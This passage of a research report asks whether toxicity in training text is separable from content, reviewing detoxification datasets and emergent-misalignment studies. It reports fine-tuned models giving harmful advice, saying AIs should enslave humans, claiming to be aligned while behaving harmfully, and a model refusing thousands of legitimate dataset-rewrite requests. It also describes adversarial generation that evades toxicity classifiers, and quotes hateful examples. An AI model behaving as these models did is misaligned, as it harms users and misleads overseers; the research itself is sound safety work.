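The second sentence has no slur in it, but the word "so" still relies on the idea that English people steal.

Philosophers have not settled the dispute. Stojnić and Lepore argue in their 2025 book *Inflammatory Language* that the sound or written shape of a slur sets off bad associations by itself. Their evidence includes a common Mandarin filler word that offends some English speakers because it resembles the N-word. Hom counters that when racists use "Monday" as code for the N-word, it carries the slur's force without sharing its sound or spelling. Jeshion (2025) argues that theories with several mechanisms can explain cases that defeat theories with only one. A rewriter that relies on a list of banned strings would flag the harmless filler and pass "Monday".

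### Hostility without hostile words

Researchers have built large collections of sentences like the one about the spoons. For *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief and colleagues (2021) gathered 22,056 tweets from prominent American extremist groups, of which 6,346, or 29%, express hate implicitly. Annotators labeled each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither, then sorted the implicit tweets into six classes: white grievance, incitement to violence, claims of inferiority, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and threats. They also wrote down whom each implicit tweet targeted and what it implied.

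In that last step, annotators do the reverse of detoxification by making a hidden claim explicit. Their ability to do this is good evidence that the hostility is part of the content, because they would have no implied statement to write down if the tweet were hostile only in tone.

Hartvigsen and colleagues built ToxiGen, the machine-written collection of statements about minority groups, by giving the language model GPT-3 lists of example sentences about a group and having it continue them. For part of the collection, a toxicity classifier scored the possible continuations as GPT-3 chose each word, and the program favoured likely continuations that the classifier would misjudge. After hostile examples it steered towards text that the classifier scored as harmless, and after friendly ones towards text that the classifier would flag. People who checked a sample still labelled 94.5% of the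 toxic statements as hate speech, so a program can make hostile wording look innocent to a classifier without hiding the hostility from people. Because the method selects for a classifier's mistakes, error rates on these statements overstate how often classifiers fail on ordinary text.

Posts written by people offer a fairer test. *LLM in the Loop* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) combined posts from four datasets, drawn largely from social media, that annotators had labelled as hate speech. About half came from a dataset with annotators in five regions, from which the team kept only the posts labelled hateful in all five. As a baseline, they ran a widely used toxicity classifier on some of these posts unchanged, and it labelled 31% of them non-toxic. After they deleted the toxic words, it labelled 65% non-toxic.

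Both figures suggest that hate is not just a matter of vocabulary. The classifier missed 31% of the posts that people considered hateful, and it still flagged 35% after a program had deleted the toxic words. Some of that 35% may contain rude words that the program missed. The 31% may also be too high for hate speech in general, because the test left out posts that a language model had refused to rewrite, and these probably included many of the most openly hateful.

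### How many sentences people could rewrite

The most direct evidence on whether toxicity can be separated from content is how many toxic sentences annotators managed to rewrite. In *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024) had native speakers go through toxic sentences in five languages and rewrite each one they could make non-toxic without changing its meaning.

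| Language | Toxic sentences | Rewritten | Share | Where the sentences came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3,521 | 1,103 | 31% | Comments, mainly on politics, labelled offensive, toxic or hateful |
| Amharic | 2,995 | 1,000 | 33% | Tweets labelled offensive |
| Hindi | 2,328 | 1,007 | 43% | Posts labelled profane or offensive |
| Arabic | 2,100 | 1,181 | 56% | Several abuse datasets, one on misogyny, and translated English comments |
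| Chinese | 1,380 | 1,000 | 72% | Posts on gender, race, region and LGBTQ issues, preselected |

Across the five languages, annotators rewrote 5,291 of 12,324 sentences, or 43%. The other 57% can't be taken as the share of toxic text in which the toxicity is part of the meaning.

Dementieva and colleagues wanted vulgar or profane sentences whose message could be hostile or neutral but should not involve deep insults or hatred. Annotators who followed this rule would have set aside a hateful sentence even if they could think of a milder version. The totals of 1,000, 1,000 and 1,007 also look like targets, since the team later used exactly 1,000 pairs per language. If annotators stopped once they had enough, some of the leftover sentences are ones that nobody tried to rewrite. In four of the five languages, a single annotator handled each sentence.

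The Chinese share is high partly because of how the team selected sentences. They chose sentences that contained between one and five toxic words from a list, with those words making up less than half the text, then kept only those that scored above 0.978 on a toxicity classifier. Such sentences tend to be openly rude in a few places, which an editor can change. But annotators could also label a Chinese sentence neutral, so not all of the 380 sentences that dropped out were ones a rewriter had failed to fix.

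The variation across the five languages is still informative. Annotators rewrote the most where the team had selected sentences for visible toxic words, and the least where the sentences came from hostile political argument. We would expect this if some toxicity is in the words and some is in the claims, but the languages also had different annotators and sources, so the comparison can't establish it.

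Dementieva and colleagues had GPT-4 classify the edits in the successful rewrites. Between 2% and 14% of the edits, depending on the language, inserted new material, and the rest deleted or reworded text. In one Amharic pair, the original says, roughly, "You trash, I don't want to see your face at the moment", and the rewrite begins "You are not a good person". The annotator kept the low opinion and stated it politely. Workers on the English ParaDetox data who changed "moron" to "person" dropped the opinion, but their rewrites also count as detoxification.

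### Refusal is not impossibility

Yuan and colleagues ran a similar exercise with a language model in place of the annotators. They gave GPT-4o mini 11,905 hateful posts and asked it to rewrite each one, check that the meaning had survived, and check that the hatred was gone. The model refused 4,103 posts. A more detailed prompt produced rewrites for 474 of these, and the resulting dataset, ParaDeHate, has 8,276 pairs. In an earlier run on ordinary toxic sentences, the model kept refusing some texts, which Yuan and colleagues suggest may be meaningless or "inherently irredeemable".

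The arithmetic gives no support to that guess. Subtracting the refusals and adding back the recovered posts gives

11,905 − 4,103 + 474 = 8,276

which is exactly the size of the dataset. All 3,629 missing posts, or 30% of the total, are therefore refusals. Not one went missing because the model attempted a rewrite and found that the meaning was lost or the hatred was still there.

A refusal mostly reflects how a company trained its model. In a trial on 20 ordinary toxic sentences, GPT-4o rewrote 70% and GPT-4o mini 80%, but whether a sentence can be rewritten doesn't depend on which model is asked. A different prompt also produced rewrites of 474 posts that had been refused, which supports the same conclusion. Some of the remaining posts may well be impossible to detoxify faithfully, but the refusals don't show which ones or how many.

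The 8,276 successes are also somewhat doubtful. The same model wrote and judged the rewrites, and it approved all of them, so its standard was probably lenient. Yuan and colleagues consider hate speech arguably harder to detoxify than ordinary toxic language, but by one measure it needed less change. When they trained the small model BART on these pairs, its rewrites of hate speech had an average similarity of 0.78 to the originals, compared with 0.70 when they trained and tested it on model-written pairs for ordinary toxic sentences. However, this measure can't distinguish a rewrite that keeps a harmless point from one that keeps the hateful claim.

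A better test would borrow from *Latent Hatred* by asking people to write down whom each post targets and what it implies. Each person would see only the original or the rewrite of a given post. If both versions led to the same hostile statement, the rewrite would have kept the hostility. If only the original led to a hostile statement, the rewrite would have changed the content. Annotators could also use separate labels for posts that are impossible to rewrite and posts they would rather not rewrite.

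### From profanity to harmful claim

The counts, though flawed, are also evidence against the view that toxicity is always part of the meaning. Annotators rewrote nearly a third of the German sentences and more than half of the Arabic ones, mostly with small edits. The two views are easier to reconcile if each is right about different kinds of toxic text. The table orders four kinds by how much of the harm rewording can remove.

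| Kind | Example | What an editor can do | What happens to the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | The bloody bus was late again. | Delete the swear word | The facts survive, with less feeling |
| Insult | Our landlord is an idiot. | State the criticism calmly, or drop it | The criticism survives only if the editor states it |
| Slur | The new lodger is a Limey. | Use the neutral name | The group survives, the contempt does not |
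| Harmful claim | Your grandmother's chest pain can wait until morning. | Correct or delete the claim | A milder wording leaves the harm in place |

Profanity fits the removable-style view best. On Potts's theory, removing it does lose the feeling it expressed, but the swearing made no claim about anyone, so the editor has no claim to preserve or correct.

An editor who rewrites an insult has to choose whether to keep the criticism in it. "Our landlord makes foolish decisions" keeps a criticism that the landlord could dispute, while "Our landlord is a person" keeps almost nothing. Some insults contain an accusation in a single word. *Lügenpresse*, "lying press", is among the most common toxic terms that Dementieva and colleagues found in their German sentences. Replacing it with "press" deletes the accusation, which "newspapers that publish falsehoods" would keep in a politer form. If a sentence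 was meant only to hurt someone, there is nothing to restate, and an honest editor has to leave it out.

Whether replacing a slur with a neutral name removes the toxicity depends largely on the rest of the text. The replacement is enough in the lodger example but not in the spoons example. Dementieva and colleagues found a similar difference when they grouped English toxic sentences by features that GPT-4 had assigned. Vulgar sentences mainly needed deletions, while condescending ones, some of which showed racial or gender bias, needed more extensive rewording. This is only modest support for the ordering, because the groups depend on GPT-4's own descriptions.

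Many posts belong to several kinds at once. In "Bloody Limeys, count the spoons", an editor can remove the swearing and the slur and still leave an accusation of theft, which sounds more reasonable without them. The ordering also does not rank the kinds by severity. A slur shouted at a lodger in the street may do more damage than a false claim in a pamphlet, even though an editor can remove the slur from a transcript with one substitution but can only contradict or delete the claim.

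## The case that models learn a kind of speaker

The third view is about what a model learns from thousands of texts together, whereas the first two are about what an editor can remove from a text. It holds that training shifts a model towards the kind of speaker who would write those texts, so the model also behaves like that speaker on subjects the texts never covered. On this view, style and content both matter because both are evidence of who is writing.

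Models are pretrained on web text written by nurses, trolls, lawyers and novelists, and a sentence that a nurse begins tends to end differently from one that a troll begins. A model therefore predicts text better if its internal state reflects which sort of writer produced the opening lines. The kind of speaker whose habits a model reproduces is its persona. Developers fine-tune a chatbot to have the persona of a helpful assistant, but its parameters can still produce other personas, and further training may elicit one of them. The argument holds even if the model does not reason about authors, provided that the changes to its parameters have much the same effect as an inference.

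### An experiment with insecure code

The best-known evidence comes from computer code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each reply was code with a security hole, given without comment. In one, the code copies a file as the user asked, then gives everyone on the computer permission to alter the copy. The replies aren't rude, and hardly any toxicity classifier would flag them.

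The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks, and its behaviour also changed in ways unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues asked it everyday questions, such as what to do when bored, and had another language model score the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they fit human values. They counted low-scoring answers as misaligned. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned version did 20% of the time. Its outputs included a suggestion that a user who was fed up with her husband consider a hitman, and a claim that AIs should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of examples. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%.

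The controls matter more to the argument than the headline result. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had openly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intent causes the misalignment, rather than the content of its messages alone.

This control is hard to explain if the harm lies in the text alone, because the replies kept the same style and content and only the request changed. But it doesn't prove the persona view. Insecure code is a less surprising reply to someone who has asked for it, so training on the teaching version may simply have changed the model less.

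Later experiments also suggest that the apparent speaker of a harmful text matters. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this without training, by putting harmful advice into the prompt either as the assistant's own earlier answers or as documents with the same wording. With documents, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions stayed below 1%, which was 30.0 percentage points lower than with assistant answers for risky financial advice and 31.6 points lower for extreme sports. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found something similar in fine-tuning. Documents written by people did not reliably misalign a model, but machine-written questions and answers based on the same content did. The conversion may have changed more than the layout, so this is weaker evidence than the prompt experiment. Still,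 unlike a document about bad advice, an answer in the assistant's voice shows a model how the assistant behaves, not just that such advice exists.

### How style and content add up

The persona view can be put in terms of probability. A commenter on Jonathan Bostock's 2025 post *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* describes a model's output as a mixture of what different personas would write, and fine-tuning as something like a Bayesian update on that mixture:

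P(persona | texts) ∝ P(persona) × P(texts | persona)

To see what this implies for rewriting, suppose that only two personas matter, a careful adviser and a malicious one, and that before fine-tuning the malicious one is a million times less likely. The training data are rude answers with dangerous advice. In each answer, the danger multiplies the odds of the malicious persona by four and the rudeness multiplies them by a further three, for a total factor of 12. Six answers are enough to make the malicious persona the likelier one, since 12⁶ is about three million.

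If an editor makes every answer polite but leaves the advice unchanged, the style factor falls from 3 to ½, because politeness is more common among careful advisers. Each answer then multiplies the odds by 4 × ½ = 2. The malicious persona still becomes more likely than the careful one, but after 20 answers instead of six, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. That is a small delay, since fine-tuning sets often contain thousands of answers. If the style factor fell below ¼, the polite answers would push the model towards the careful adviser even though their advice was bad.

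So the persona view alone doesn't settle whether a milder style is enough, because that depends on how much style influences models relative to content, which only experiments can show. The arithmetic also oversimplifies by treating every answer as independent evidence, though training examples repeat one another. It predicts an almost complete switch of persona, but 80% of the insecure-code model's answers were not misaligned, so either the switch was partial or the new persona seldom gives misaligned ones.

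### Persona features inside GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for personas inside a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs had 2.1 million of these components, called features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity, and researchers work out what it represents by reading the texts on which it is most active.

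Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and found that these misaligned the model too. They then measured how active each feature was on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept 1,000 features that had become more active. To find out which of these affect behaviour, they steered the model while it wrote:

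h′ = h + αd

Here h is the model's activity at one layer, d is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the push. A feature passed if a positive α made the original GPT-4o misaligned and a negative α made the misaligned copies behave better. The analysis concentrated on the ten features with the strongest effects.

The most powerful of the ten features is one they named "toxic persona". In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and strengthening it made the model answer like a comic-book villain. Several of the others relate to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. The toxic persona feature became more active in every misaligned model they examined, and this increase distinguished all of them from the well-behaved models. After training that rewarded wrong answers, references to a "bad boy persona" also appeared in some reasoning models'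 notes, which they write before answering.

Steering is better evidence than correlation because it changes the feature directly and the behaviour changes as a result. The features' names are still interpretations. The experiment shows that a direction active on villains' speech also controls misbehaviour, but it doesn't show that the model contains a character.

Some of the features also relate to tone. Wang and colleagues trained models on two kinds of wrong advice, one obvious and one subtle, with more technical detail in the subtle kind. The obviously wrong advice tended to increase the activity of features for satire and sarcastic fiction. The subtly wrong advice tended to increase the activity of one they called "understatement", which is active where fiction plays down something serious. The sentence about the grandmother's chest pain is a similar understatement. On average, the subtle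 advice misaligned models slightly more. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which excluded absurd or satirical answers as incoherent. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of those answers.

### Tone and content, varied separately

If both tone and content are evidence about the speaker, an experimenter would want to vary each while holding the other fixed. That gives four combinations, and existing studies cover three of them.

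Bad medical advice is the standard example of polite text with harmful content. In 2025, Turner and colleagues built datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. In the medical set, when a parent says a child has swallowed a cleaning product, the assistant calmly recommends a kitchen remedy. Betley and colleagues report that training on these sets produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared the three sets on Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, and measured rates of 21.7% for the medical advice, 13.9% for the financial advice and 6.4% for the sports advice.

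A toxicity filter would rank the three kinds of advice in the opposite order. When the study's training answers were rated for how openly harmful they were, the sports advice was the most blatant. The comparison shows that harmful advice can misalign a model without sounding harmful, but it can't show that subtle harm is worse, because the three sets of advice also differ in subject.

The evidence on profane text with harmless content comes from an informal 2025 study by a researcher who writes as megasilverfist, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*. The researcher had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, describe subjects from a list of Wikipedia titles, then had another model rewrite the descriptions with frequent swearing and the same facts. Because the rewriter sometimes added hostility or speculation, two models screened every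 rewrite and rejected anything hostile to the reader or contemptuous of a people or place. About 2,000 answers passed both screens and became the training set. The researcher fine-tuned one copy of Llama on these and another on the original clean answers, then asked both copies the questions from the insecure-code experiment.

The swearing copy changed a great deal, but mostly it came to answer like a person who swears. When a user said they were bored, it swore at them, asked what was boring them and suggested it might be able to help. Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it often proposed left-wing policies such as a global minimum wage. The automatic judge gave many such answers very low scores, so the researcher read the 75 lowest-scoring ones. Ten were clearly malicious, and another two were selfish without malice. The copy trained on clean answers gave no malicious answers.

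The judge marked answers down for profanity. In an early run, it gave 10 out of 100 to a foul-mouthed but harmless description of the Svalbard seed vault. megasilverfist switched to another judge and told it not to count profanity as misalignment if the message was helpful, which reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. An automatic score for a model that swears therefore partly measures the swearing, a weakness that toxicity classifiers share.

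This makes the hand count the most useful figure in the study, but it is small. One person made the judgements, and relatives checked ten of them. The ten malicious answers are 13% of the 75 worst-rated answers, not of everything the model wrote. The clean copy also trained on a larger set, which included answers whose profane versions had failed the screening.

The fourth combination is hostile text with harmful content, ideally the same bad advice as in the medical set, delivered with insults. No such dataset has turned up. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists 49 training sets from this field, and none is a hostile version of the polite advice. Two contain "evil" answers, but the counterpart to each is well-behaved, so the paired sets differ in both tone and content.

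| | Harmless content | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral tone | Good advice and secure code: no broad misalignment (GPT-4o) | Bad medical advice: 21.7% of answers misaligned (Qwen2.5) |
| Profane or hostile tone | Factual answers with swearing: 10 clearly malicious among the 75 worst-rated (Llama-3.1-8B) | No matched dataset found |

The cells come from different models, training sets and judges, and one is a count of selected answers while another is a rate, so subtracting one from another would not give the effect of tone or content. To measure either effect, an experimenter would have to fill all four cells using a single model. Someone cleaning training data would most want to compare the two cells on the right, because their difference measures the effect of a politer tone when the advice stays bad.

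The nearest thing to that comparison comes from O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They rewrote the answers in the medical, financial and sports sets in German, in capital letters, in Shakespearean English and as poetry, then fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on each version and on the original. Without any protective measure, the models gave risky advice to 49% of new questions on the same subjects and averaged 41% misalignment on other tests, where they also used the new style. Bad advice therefore remained harmful to train on across very different styles. However, the figures average over all five versions, so we can't tell from them whether capitals did more damage than poetry, and none of the new styles is hostile in the way an insult is.

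### Old names for birds

Word choice can change a model's persona even when nothing in the text is rude or harmful. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case. In December 2025, a team led by Jan Betley fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on requests to name a bird, each answered with one of 208 outdated names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838), such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". The model then took on the persona of someone from the 19th century on subjects unrelated to birds.

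Ornithologists now call that bird the swallow-tailed kite. Both names refer to the same animal, so in Frege's terms they differ in colouring. A faithful paraphrase could replace one with the other without losing any information about the bird. But the old name is strong evidence of when the speaker lived, and the model's behaviour shifted to match that period.

This result is the cleanest support for the claim that style alone can carry a persona. Encouragingly for someone who rewrites data, modernising the old bird names would presumably remove the effect, but a rewriter looking for toxicity would have no reason to change them. The team found a much weaker effect in open models. Clarke and colleagues later raised it above 70% in two small open models by mixing in current bird names, but only when the prompt included a name that had accompanied the old bird names in training.

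### Harmless data with similar results

The main objection to the persona view is that odd but harmless data can also misalign a model. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two such datasets in *Position*, a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field. One contained 5,000 expressions of unpopular taste in art, music and architecture. The other contained 200 correct answers with a scatological theme from Bostock's study, such as that a farmer who wants better crops might spread manure.

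Gupta and colleagues asked each model the eight standard questions 150 times and discarded incoherent answers. The model with unpopular tastes gave 54 misaligned answers out of 918, or 5.88%, and the scatological model gave 47 out of 1,039, or 4.52%. They compare these with published rates of 4.01% after training on insecure code, and below 10% after training small models on the extreme-sports advice. If scatological data does as much damage as insecure code, the damage may have little to do with a malicious speaker. Any unfamiliar data might weaken a model's safety training.

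Weak measurement could also explain some of it. When Gupta and colleagues had a newer judge score the same answers from the model with unpopular tastes, the misalignment rate rose from 3.72% to 8.02%. With the older judge, counting a score of exactly 30 as misaligned raised the rate from 3.72% to 9.62%. Many of the differences that researchers report between datasets are no larger than these. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) adds that eight questions give little statistical power, and finds consistent emergent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. The profanity study used the same eight questions and a model with eight billion parameters.

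Bostock's own results also point towards unfamiliarity. He fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1-nano on the scatological answers and another on normal answers to the same questions, and the scatological copy gave harmful replies much more often. But the scatological answers were also harder for the model to predict. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the training text, fell from about 6 to 1 on the scatological answers and from 3 to 1 on the normal ones, so the drop was roughly two and a half times as large in the scatological training.

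In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, using either the most up-voted or the most down-voted answers. Both sets caused broad misalignment. Up-voted chemistry answers are unlikely to be malicious, so something other than malice must contribute. But the down-voted answers caused more misalignment than the up-voted answers to the same questions, so the differences between bad and good answers seem to matter too.

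### What unfamiliarity leaves unexplained

Defenders of the persona view can point out that the harmless datasets raise the misalignment rate only a little. Owain Evans, a co-author of the insecure-code study, commented under Bostock's post that fine-tuning on ordinary data can produce 1% to 2% misalignment on these questions. Against that baseline, unfamiliar content adds three or four percentage points, compared with 20 or more for bad medical advice. But the larger figures come from larger models, which weakens this argument. On the small models where researchers have tried both kinds of data, the gap is narrow.

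A variation on Bostock's experiment provides a better reply. Another commenter rewrote the scatological answers in mystical language, describing what appears on the pavement as "the same awareness that appears as the walker". These answers were even harder to predict than the plain ones, with a starting loss of about 7, yet they caused less misalignment. If unfamiliarity were the whole cause, they should have caused more. However, this was only one informal run.

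The behaviour models pick up often resembles their training text, which also suggests that they learn a kind of speaker. If unfamiliar data only weakened a model's good habits in general, there would be no obvious reason for this resemblance. Models trained on old bird names spoke as if they were in the past, and models trained on swearing spoke like a person who swears. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code talked more about control and invading privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

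Some evidence also points to a shared mechanism. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, by Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), reports that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets end up with the same internal direction for general misalignment. It also finds that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient result of training than misbehaviour confined to one subject. In a later note with preliminary results, megasilverfist compared models trained on profanity with other misaligned models and found at least two distinct directions. The two findings are compatible if harmful advice leads to one persona and swearing to another.

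The persona view has its own weakness, because people can use it to explain almost any result after the fact. One commenter suggested that people who answer "dog poo" when asked what they might find on a pavement are more likely to misbehave in other ways. That may be true, but if someone can find a suitable character to explain every result, the view has not predicted any of them.

Some models also don't fit the idea of a single coherent character well. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 on six kinds of harmful data. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others identified as aligned AI systems. A deceitful character might behave harmfully while claiming to be aligned, but so might a model whose behaviour and self-description come from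 different parts of its training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to keep personas apart, making its answers erratic whichever persona the prompt calls for.

Telling these accounts apart requires more than a single misalignment rate, and in November 2026 Domingues and colleagues published a benchmark, EMERGE, that separates eight kinds of misbehaviour. They include deception, discrimination, abusive language and flattery of the user. The benchmark has 3,202 test items, excludes those on the subject of the training data, and checks whether a model has simply become less capable. For each behaviour it compares the rate before fine-tuning, r, with the rate after, r′:

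Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

The division puts common and rare behaviours on one scale. If deception rises from 60% to 80%, for example, Δ is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, because deception has risen by half of the 40 percentage points it could have risen.

They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each. The standard eight questions gave a fair idea of how much a model had changed overall, but not of which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code scored an average of zero on the standard questions, yet their discrimination scores rose by an average of 0.18. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the shifts. But because those good answers were ordinary, the comparison cannot rule out unfamiliar training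 data as the cause.

The 13 datasets do not include the unpopular tastes, the scatological answers or the profane facts. Running the benchmark on those could produce evidence against the persona view. If that view is right, a model trained on profane facts should become more abusive but hardly more deceptive, and a model trained on scatological answers should show a different pattern. If unfamiliarity is the main cause, the models' profiles should be similar.

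## What a change of register changes

The three views differ on what changes when an editor moves a text from one register to another. If toxicity is a removable style, an editor should be able to turn an abusive forum post into something like a news report and keep all its claims. If contempt is part of the meaning, the conversion changes the content. If models learn a kind of speaker, the conversion matters even when the claims stay the same, because a reporter is a different kind of speaker from a forum user.

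### Features that serve a situation

The linguist Douglas Biber has argued since the 1980s that features are common in a register because they suit its situation. People in conversation address each other directly and have little time to plan, so they often use contractions, "I" and "you". Writers of official documents have time to plan and readers who cannot interrupt, so they pack information into long noun phrases. In 1988, Biber counted 67 such features in 481 texts and found groups of features whose frequencies rise and fall together across registers.

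Biber reserves the word "style" for features that reflect taste rather than the situation, such as a novelist's fondness for long sentences. This report has so far used the word more broadly. Features that serve a situation are harder for a rewriter to change without loss. In a forum argument, for example, "you" refers to the person under attack, and a news report has no such person to address. When Claude Haiku labelled harmless comments toxic because they contained "you", as described earlier, it was penalising one of the clearest signs of conversation.

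Consider the remark "He's English, so count the spoons". A news report can't give its readers that advice, but it can report that somebody else gave it:

> A landlady has advised guests to count the spoons after an English lodger moved in.

The stereotype is still there, but it is now the landlady's view, and the reporter does not endorse it. Since stance is part of content, the content has changed. Someone cleaning training data may welcome the change, but the result is closer to recontextualization than to paraphrase.

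Gracheva (2023) points out that registers vary a good deal from text to text and even within a text, so an instruction to rewrite something "as a forum post" leaves the rewriter many choices, some of which affect the content.

### Two ways of saying the same thing

Sociolinguists, who study how language varies between groups and settings, have a similar dispute. In the 1960s, William Labov went into three New York department stores and asked the staff where to find goods that he knew were on the fourth floor. In the most expensive store, 62% of the staff he asked pronounced at least some of the r's in "fourth floor", compared with 20% in the cheapest. Pronouncing the r signals social standing but doesn't change which floor the speaker means. Labov called such forms variants, or different ways of saying the same thing.

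He and others then extended the idea to grammar, for example by treating "My bike was stolen" and "They stole my bike" as variants. In 1978, Beatriz Lavandera objected that words and constructions have meanings, so a researcher who calls two of them equivalent has to show that they are. Pronunciation doesn't raise this problem, because an r has no meaning and pronouncing it differently can't change what a sentence means. She suggested a weaker requirement, that the two forms serve comparable functions in conversation. Labov replied that the two sentences only had to describe the same state of affairs.

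Labov's standard is close to Frege's idea that two sentences can express the same thought and differ only in colouring. It is enough for an editor who cares only about the facts. But "They stole my bike" can hint at a particular "they", and in a comment under a news story about immigrants, that hint alone may accuse immigrants of the theft. An editor who claims to have kept the content, including its stance, should therefore have to show that the meaning is the same, as Lavandera argues. Very few changes of register affect only pronunciation or spelling, so most need checking.

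### Models trained on a single register

Register also affects what a model learns. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to sort English web pages by register, then trained a separate model on each register. Every model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on up to 100 billion tokens. The team averaged each model's accuracy across nine benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

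| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best mixture: instructions, informational instructions, descriptions and opinion | 0.475 |
| Unfiltered web text | 0.457 |
| Descriptions of things or people | 0.452 |
| Opinion, including reviews and sermons | 0.447 |
| How-to instructions | 0.447 |
| Narrative, including news and blogs | 0.441 |
| Forum discussion | 0.431 |
| Interviews and speeches | 0.422 |
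| News alone | 0.418 |
| Advertising and commercial sites | 0.393 |
| Machine translation | 0.374 |
| Song lyrics and poems | 0.358 |

Opinion did surprisingly well and news surprisingly badly. Adding opinion to a mixture of instructions and descriptions raised the score from 0.466 to 0.475. Adding narrative lowered it slightly to 0.472, and adding forum discussion as well lowered it to 0.464, perhaps only because less room remained for the more useful registers.

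The registers in the experiment differ in topic as well as style, so the results don't show that rewriting opinionated posts as neutral news would make a model less capable. The how-to model, for example, did especially well on questions about handling physical objects, which many how-to pages are about. To isolate register, a team would have to write the same documents in several registers and train a model on each version. Myntti and colleagues measured only capability, so their scores don't show whether opinion or forum text makes a model more hostile. They also trained only one model per dataset, so a gap as small as the one between 0.475 and 0.472 could be due to chance.

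### The same message in two dialects

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) came closer to holding content fixed. It varied dialect, which goes with a group of speakers, whereas register goes with a situation. The experiment adapted the matched-guise technique, which psychologists devised around 1960. In the original version, listeners heard recordings of the same bilingual people speaking each of their languages, took them for different people, and rated their characters. Any difference in the ratings had to come from the language.

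In place of recordings, Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to adjectives like "lazy" or "intelligent". No prompt mentioned race. For N pairs, each with a dialect version aᵢ and a standard version sᵢ, the score for an adjective w is

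q(w) = (1/N) Σ log [P(w | aᵢ) / P(w | sᵢ)]

A positive score means the model links the adjective more strongly with the dialect. If "lazy" had a probability of 0.002 after every dialect tweet and 0.001 after every translation, its score would be log 2, or about 0.69.

The team tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that the models linked most strongly with the dialect were on average more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded since 1933. The models also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of dialect speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. These percentages combine the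 translated pairs with unpaired tweets that also differ in topic, though the team reports consistent results for both.

When the prompts named African Americans, the same models produced much more favourable adjectives. GPT-3.5, unlike GPT-3, was also trained on human feedback, meaning people's judgements of which answers are better. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives linked with African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For adjectives linked with the dialect, the averages were about −1.1 and −1.0, a difference well within chance. Training on feedback had apparently improved how the model described African Americans when they were named, but not how it described people who used the dialect.

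This supports the view that models infer a kind of speaker from form as well as content. It also shows that a prejudice can disappear from a model's direct answers and still affect its behaviour when the wording of a prompt triggers it.

### Retests on newer models

All 12 models are now old; the most recent is a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Later studies confirm that dialect still affects how models judge a speaker, but the effects they find are smaller or less consistent.

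The comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 is weak because OpenAI may have changed more than the feedback between the two. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, avoided this problem by training one model, Llama 3 8B, with three different feedback methods and measuring it before and after. The covert associations hardly changed, while the overt ones changed more easily. Covertly, Llama linked both the most unfavourable and the most favourable traits with the dialect, and neutral traits with standard English.

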